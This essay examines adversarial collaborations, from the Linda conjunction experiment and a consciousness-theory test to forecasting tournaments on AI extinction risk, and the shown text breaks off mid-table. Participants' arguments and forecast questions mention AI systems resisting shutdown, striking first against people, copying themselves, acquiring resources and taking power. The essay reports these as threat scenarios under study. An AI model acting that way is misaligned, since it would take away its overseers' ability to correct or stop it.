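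It concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that people stop making this mistake when the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, but Daniel Kahneman had found that they still make it. Hertwig blamed the word "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that people would make the same mistake with that wording.

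### Choosing opponents and an arbiter

The opponents need to really disagree and be willing to be proven wrong. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the people with the most extreme views may be the least willing to take part. A project on AI risk between someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 10% would probably go smoothly and settle very little. It is a warning sign if no possible result would embarrass anyone on the team. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main defenders refuse.

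If the disagreement is deep, the opponents also appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. Under the 2001 protocol, the arbiter records predictions, settles disputes over design and controls the data. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter in the Linda project.

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration is keeping the two sides talking. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings and split the sides into separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she couldn't favour either side. The 2001 protocol warns that "Delay is likely to breed discord," and trouble usually shows up as missed deadlines.

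### Restating the other view and agreeing on terms

Before designing a test, each side should restate the other's position until the other side accepts the summary. The 2001 protocol doesn't include this step, although Latham and Erez did something close to it by reviewing each other's work. A team that skips this step can spend months testing a claim that nobody holds. Suppose Ben summarizes Ana's view as "AI will come to hate us", when she expects AI systems to pursue other goals and harm people along the way. If he shows her the summary, she can correct it at once. Otherwise she will object only after seeing the results, when her objection will look like an excuse.

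Agreeing on terms can take far longer. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether both are equally rigid, or whether extremists on both sides are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and each adversary rated every one for quality and political bias. The only measure that survived was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

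This prevented anyone from choosing a measure that favoured their own theory, but it also narrowed the question. Someone whose theory is about intolerance of ambiguity could accept every result and still keep the theory. A team studying AI risk could face the same problem with "loss of control" if the only definition everyone accepted left out the scenarios Ana fears most.

### Deciding in advance what would count against whom

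Each side then writes down which results would at least partly change its mind and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. The arbiter keeps the record because people misremember their predictions.

Bowes and colleagues left their criteria open and planned to decide together what the results meant. Across two studies of 6,181 people, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Defenders of the theory that conservatives are more rigid can say that the difference exists, while defenders of equal rigidity can say that it is practically zero. The adversaries did agree that broad claims of a strong link were unwarranted. Setting a threshold beforehand would have made it clearer which theory had failed.

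Even a clear criterion may test something that neither side cares much about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a project comparing three theories of consciousness. To find an experiment for which every theory has a prediction, the team may have to settle for one that is peripheral to the theories. Some theorists can then make a prediction only by adding assumptions, which they can easily drop later.

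Their solution is to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and to have the theorists state how confident they are in each prediction. Suppose a theory's supporters give a result a 90% chance and its critics give it 50%. If the result doesn't appear, the evidence favours the critics by five to one, because they gave that outcome a 50% chance and the supporters gave it 10%. Had the supporters said 55%, the evidence would favour the critics by only about 1.1 to one. Low confidence on every side is therefore a sign, before anyone collects data, that the experiment won't settle much.

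### Running the test and publishing what remains

Hertwig, Kahneman and Mellers agreed that each side could add one experiment after the first. The table shows the students' average estimate of how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. A different group of students judged each one. In two of the experiments, they also estimated how many fitted "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

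| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment people made the mistake with both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted. But nobody made it on a similar question about a man called James, and the team suspected that the fillers explained the difference. Hertwig proposed removing them, and people stopped making the mistake with his phrase. Kahneman then proposed adding more, and the mistake came back. None of the three had expected fillers to matter this much.

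Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise, but still thought the other two experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in those two, but thought it explained the second one well. They published these interpretations separately within their joint paper, which states that they still disagreed at the end. The project had exposed a limit to each side's claim and changed both their views slightly. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with 1,032 people and published their conclusion under the title *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

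A project can still fail at the last stage, joint publication. Under the 2001 protocol, the collaborators agree in advance on the length of any separate comments, so that a disappointed side can't obscure the result with lengthy objections. Isch and colleagues know of one team that abandoned its joint paper and published separately.

### What participants say about it

Isch and colleagues tried to contact all 87 people behind 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects replied, including three who had been arbiters. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, ten said yes (about 34%), seven said no (24%) and twelve said it was complicated (41%).

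The 34% may include scientists who didn't change their own minds, because the question asked about "either of you" and a person could answer yes if only their opponent had moved. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. The survey also relied on memory and had no record of beliefs before and after the projects. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results hadn't justified it, since both sides had usually been exaggerating.

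Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because of long arguments over methods. Most also thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 participants would do it again, although nine of those would want the right opponent or question.

All of these respondents had completed or nearly completed their projects, and many abandoned projects probably never became public. The survey is good evidence that a finished collaboration can be worth the trouble, but it is not evidence of how often new ones will be finished or how bitter the failures are.

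### The test of two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration to publish results so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of brain cells influences itself, and the theory's proponents think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the brain.

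ARC-COGITATE, the group that ran the project, dates its start to a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. Leading proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and approved the criteria for passing and failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023) before the results came out. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

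*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured each participant's brain activity in one of three ways, including electrodes that epilepsy patients already had inside their skulls. The table gives the main predictions and findings.

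| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what the person sees | Predicted: best at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. Found: this pattern. | Predicted: in the prefrontal cortex too. Found: the type of picture, but not its identity and hardly its orientation. |
| How long the activity lasts | Predicted: as long as the picture is visible. Found: for the type of picture, but not for its orientation. | Predicted: a burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. Found: only the first burst. |
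| Which areas synchronize | Predicted: areas at the back, throughout. Found: only brief synchrony. | Predicted: the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognize faces or objects, briefly. Found: not on the planned measure, but on one added later. |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when the picture appeared, so weak equipment is unlikely to explain the result. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony. Limited measurement is a more plausible explanation for that result, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

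The passes also deserve some caution because the criteria were lenient. Success on one feature of a picture was often enough. Integrated information theory passed the duration test even though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible.

Each side read the results as mostly favourable to its own theory. Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly, defending integrated information theory, said the results supported the view that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness, and blamed the missing synchrony on the shortage of electrodes. Stanislas Dehaene, defending workspace theory, emphasized the first prefrontal burst and the brief connections between distant areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, notes that workspace proponents have also published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined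 to name a winner. They had pointed out that theorists could revise their claims about brain regions and keep a theory's mathematical or computational core, which the experiment didn't test.

The wider field didn't become friendlier either. In September 2023, three months after the initial results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes this period as a low point in the debate. Koch did publicly concede a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998, that scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus links the concession to the project's results. But Koch conceded only that the field had not found such a signature, not that his preferred theory was wrong.

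After seven years, the project had exposed failed predictions on both sides, but the theorists' views had barely changed. Other scientists can still use the failures to decide which theory is worth pursuing. The work is continuing, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

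### Using AI to organize the dispute

Language models may be able to do some of the preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a project on why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the faces belong to a minority in the viewer's own community.

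The researchers used language models to extract and organize each camp's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft possible experiments. People then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the faces also belonged to a local minority. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses became more similar.

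This is a better outcome than most participants in the 2025 survey described, but the AI may not have caused it. The camps converged after seeing data that bore directly on their dispute, and there was no comparison with a project run in the ordinary way. Lower cost is the more plausible benefit of using AI. An AI system could also draft the restatement of each side's view, although only the people who hold that view can confirm that the restatement is fair.

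### Why AI catastrophe is a harder case

When the Linda results surprised everyone, Hertwig could remove the fillers and run the experiment again, but nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI under different conditions. Nor could any ethical experiment show whether it would kill a tenth of humanity. Adversaries who disagree about AI risk therefore have to use forecasts of near-term events instead of a decisive experiment, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did, with their conditional forecasts serving as the pass and fail criteria.

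Single events are usually weak evidence. Suppose Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Ben at 1%, and they agree that some warning sign is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If the sign appears, Ana should raise her estimate to 43% and Ben should raise his to only 2.9%. After five independent signs of the same strength, she would be at 98% and he at 71%. Scientists can often accumulate evidence this way by repeating an experiment. Near-term AI events are few and often share a cause, so Ana and Ben can't simply treat them as independent.

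The problem of peripheral predictions is also worse for AI risk. Researchers can run experiments on existing AI systems, for example to see whether a model resists being shut down in a simulated office. Ben could accept that it does and still deny that a future system would resist successfully in the real world. He would give up a detail and keep the core of his view, as the consciousness theorists could. To prevent this, he would have to say before the experiment how much the result would change his estimate of catastrophe, and he might honestly expect it to change very little.

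Participants are also under less pressure to finish than in a laboratory study, which ends when the data are in. They must wait years to check a forecast about 2030, and by then they may have changed jobs or lost interest.

### A joint statement without a test

Some people who disagree about AI have tried something less formal. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and quickly becomes superhuman. That month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been among the most worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

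That November, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that could replace human experts in every field, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks before long, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not come this decade. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. On policy, they supported transparency and outside audits, and wanted governments to be able to detect a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

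They left open how likely strong AGI is in the near future and how quickly its effects would spread. The two sides describe a world with strong AGI more similarly than the titles of their work suggest, and much of their dispute is about whether that world is near. Knowing where they disagree is useful, especially for readers who had assumed the two camps disagreed on everything.

The statement doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The two sides set out to list common ground, had no arbiter, and published no estimates from before and after their discussions. Their shared forecasts can't show which side is right, because both will have been correct if AI reaches top scores on the benchmarks but still can't reliably book a flight. To turn the statement into an adversarial collaboration, each side would have to give a probability for strong AGI by a fixed date and name an earlier event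 that it expects and the other side doesn't.

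## The 2022 persuasion tournament and how its forecasts turned out

Three years before that joint statement, the Forecasting Research Institute had persuaded a much larger group of people to put dates and probabilities on their views about AI, both before and after arguing with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 domain experts. (Some of the institute's pages swap the two figures, but its results include AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so 80 is too few.)

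### How the tournament worked

*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for participants, invited people to forecast threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war, and to write explanations that would change other people's views. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked who counted as an expert in what. The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant gave forecasts and reasons privately.
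2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events. The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers. Participants also voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

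Participants wrote more than five million words, and Karger estimated the time commitment at about 50 hours. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a first forecast for one question about pandemics.

### What the two groups expected from AI

The table gives the final medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

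| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous. But the 2030 estimates are tiny percentages, which people may not be able to tell apart.

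Many of the arguments that extinction was unlikely were about logistics. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, twice the extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors. Another doubted that an AI system would hunt down people who were no threat to it. On the other side, teams argued that an AI system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

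After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The median answer was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. The same people's medians for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. But the later question didn't specify a cause, and 1% and 6% are also what superforecasters and experts had given for extinction from all causes. Some participants may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their answers, in which case AGI worried them less than the increase suggests.

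The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI.

### How far four months of argument moved people

According to Karger's 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% in the private first stage, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8.

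Only the experts moved toward the other group's estimate. If both groups had given equal weight to their own first estimate and the other group's, they would have met at about 1.8%, the geometric mean of their odds. The experts moved more than half of the way to that figure, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from it.

Even the experts' change may not have come from persuasion. The narrowing is statistically significant if every forecast is treated as independent, but teammates had read the same arguments, so their forecasts may not have been independent. Karger also thinks news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts, and he puts little weight on the change. For the questions about nearer events, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the institute to measure convergence.

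Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, described "minimal convergence of beliefs" and called this a puzzle because participants had been paid to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

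Different expectations about the pace of AI progress could explain the extreme long-run forecasts without any bias. Someone who expects exponential improvement and someone who expects steady progress may agree about the next two years, when the two curves are still close together, but disagree enormously about 2100. Participants' overestimates of how worried others were are better evidence of bias, but they don't show that participants' own estimates of the risk were too high.

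Some of the disagreement may come from how fragile people think the world is in general, which an argument about AI won't change. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. But the experts were no more pessimistic than the other group about causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where there is a long record to consult. Both groups put the chance of extinction from such causes at about 0.004%.

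### What participants and critics complained about

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the other participants knew too little about it. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he recalls that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of the subject. Astral Codex Ten argues that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared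 with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

The records partly support this complaint. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. The superforecasters, who were less worried, had therefore probably heard less of the case for worry. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to attend such meetups. The teams' written summaries also contain the standard arguments, including that AI systems might improve themselves or resist being shut down, so participants at least had the chance to consider them.

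Unfamiliarity with the subject may explain some of the gap in forecasts, but probably not most of it, since more exposure doesn't seem to have narrowed it much. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants again, and most kept their forecasts. The 22 people in its follow-up project studied AI risk for much longer and still barely converged.

Participants also complained that the discussion was thin. There were 59 questions, and the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Discussion took place in comment threads, where one participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. This participant never felt connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics and wanted to set up calls.

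Karger, who read the threads as they developed, agrees that the quality varied. In some, a participant pointed out an important fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised their forecast. In others, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, a superforecaster answered that these were one man's opinion, and the discussion stalled. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

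The best evidence on this complaint is the institute's finding that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". If thin discussion were the main obstacle, the people who argued most should have changed their views noticeably more than the others. This test is imperfect, because active participants could still have had unresponsive teammates, and people with fixed views may have argued the most.

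Lack of anonymity may also have been a problem. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the institute's paper, quotes the later version's admission that not requiring anonymity throughout "may have been a mistake". Delphi-style anonymity would conflict with the calls and closer contact that participants wanted, and the tournament didn't compare the two approaches.

Finally, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The final medians seem to include dropouts' last forecasts, since they cover 88 superforecasters and only about 72 finished. If so, an expert who left in July with an estimate of 10% would still count as 10% in October. The dropouts are therefore more likely to have hidden changes of mind than to have created a false impression of agreement.

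Karger calls attrition a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed, but not for the final estimates, because the beliefs of those who stayed changed so little. He suspects those who left wouldn't have changed their beliefs much either, though nobody can check this.

Selection into the tournament is harder to correct for. The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of their fields. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks were negligible. The experts who took part may therefore have been less worried than other experts, and the superforecasters more worried than other superforecasters, in which case the true gap between the groups is wider than the one in the table.

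### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute presumably counts each date as a separate question, which would explain why participants remember there being 59. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

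| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. A forecast of 8.6% for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% gets 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25.

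Each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of 2 to 4. If the four results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But all four depend on how quickly language models were improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the combined factor could be as low as 2 to 4.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better record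 on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

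Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, because individual mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A median cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, however, as most participants did about AI. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are easy for a simple rule and are a poor test of who understands a new technology.

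### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run results therefore did not help the institute decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, although it had hoped they would.

Across the tournament, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI risk than the rest, which makes it hard to use the results in favour of either side. Worried experts can't conclude from the superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks that their 0.38% forecast is too low, and sceptics can't say that good forecasters have looked at AI risk and dismissed it.

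The lack of a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are equally good, or that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for long-run questions. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and they largely measured the same thing, so a participant's overall score depends heavily on luck and on questions about other topics, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Suppose the correlation between lasting forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so researchers would miss a real link of this size about half the time.

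The questions also did little to show which side forecast more accurately. The institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-run forecasts. If Ana puts the chance of extinction at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%, but both gave the Olympiad result a 5% chance, they get the same score on that question. A year before the scoring, Karger predicted that the results would be "muddled" and would provide little evidence about who was right on risk.

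The AI experts who did best on the tournament's other measure of skill, predicting other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have discussed forecasts together for years. The measure may therefore reflect how well people know a social group rather than how well they understand AI.

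### Errors that argument missed

In some of the threads that Karger read, arguing helped people notice that they had forgotten a fact and correct themselves. But it didn't show them how badly both groups were underestimating AI, which became clear only from events over the next three years. Some teams had written that recent progress had been faster than predicted, yet the superforecasters still ended up giving the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

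Better persuasion would have improved the forecasts only a little. If every superforecaster had adopted the experts' view, the two groups would have agreed on 8.6%, but most of the error would have remained.

A forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so a single miss might be bad luck. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but they share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Scores don't show which false belief led to a bad forecast. Some teams wrote that AI would need new breakthroughs, and others that enthusiasts had a record of being too optimistic. To find out which of these reasons misled people, researchers would have to compare the rationales of forecasters who did well with those of forecasters who did badly.

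More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, both groups will again have underestimated the pace of AI. But most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would kill people, so both groups could accept his judgment without changing their estimates of extinction risk.

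## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe

Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that superforecasters and AI experts would have agreed more if they had argued for longer, with better-informed opponents. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, which focused mainly on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed it in 2025 with an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

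### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of whom were superforecasters. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely. It expected everyone in this group to start with an estimate above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower.

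The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. As extra preparation, the institute asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation in the arguments for scepticism. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for worry would change sceptics' minds than of the reverse.

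Most of the debate took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff suggested roughly 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and asked people to spend about an hour on each of four questions that were more developed.

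### How far the estimates moved

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and their ratio fell from 250 to 167.

The median forecast among the eleven concerned participants fell from 25% before the project to 20% after it. The median of eleven forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the same participant held that place both times, so the fall reflects one person's change of mind. That participant attributed the change to relevant people having recently taken the risk more seriously than expected.

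Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. The reductions add up to 55 percentage points, and 38 of those points came from three people who attributed their change to the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to react. One of the three, who went from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement on AI risk that many leading figures had signed. Another said they had left regulation out of their earlier reasoning, so taking part may have made them notice the omission.

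The largest reduction that someone credited to the project's own discussions was from 65% to 55%. This person remained almost as afraid of AI as before, but now put a 10% chance on AI taking power without humanity soon going extinct, which they did not count as an existential catastrophe.

Among the sceptics, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Their reasons are more informative than the size of the changes:

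| First forecast | Last forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.1% | Saw danger in a period when AI has growing but incomplete control, and thought it might not care about people at all |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | Had answered a version of Carlsmith's staged questions and got about a hundredth of the direct estimate |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Had overlooked that a collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction came later |
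| 0.1% | 0.02% | Cut the forecast without explanation, then doubled it because most people were higher |
| 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Realized that later evidence would probably push the estimate up |

The person in the last row had wondered on a call how likely their forecast was to change over the next seven years. They thought there was about an even chance, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realized that this made their current forecast too low, and raised it tenfold. The low forecast was a real error, and they found it because they had to put numbers on their expectations. They made a later change "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The person in the third row corrected a misreading, while the one in the fourth was at least partly deferring to the majority.

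These corrections did little to close the gap, because they involved fractions of a percentage point. Numbers this small are also easy to get wrong. The sceptic who made the typing error said they had entered one in ten million instead of the intended one in a million, but the report's table gives the entry as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

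Rosenberg and colleagues organize their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. One is that the groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. To check, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups gave similar answers about each side's best points. They said the sceptics' best points were the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. They said the concerned side's best points included the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives to be careless.

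The report calls this "moderate evidence" against the explanation in its summary and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the institute's own staff judged whether the summaries matched and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics.

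One published transcript shows that people can summarize a view and still not see how it leads to the forecast. Blake, a sceptic, told a concerned participant with the alias Wesley that current safeguards looked inadequate and that he didn't know whether better ones would arrive in time. Wesley agreed with both points but couldn't see how they led to a forecast of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of his probability for countless outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those unknown outcomes should leave people alive.

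They ran out of time before Blake could answer, but the call had revealed an assumption his forecast depended on. Wesley thought the assumption was the most useful thing to discuss next, and that forecasts couldn't resolve most of their disagreement.

The study is still good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' complaint, that the sceptics would have agreed with the concerned group if only they had heard the arguments. These sceptics had read the case for worry, questioned people who believe it and argued about it for around 80 hours, and they continued to disagree.

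### Expectations for 2030

Another possible explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should roughly agree about the long-run risk once they both assume that a particular event has happened.

The table gives each group's median probability for seven events by 2030, followed by its median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens.

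| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
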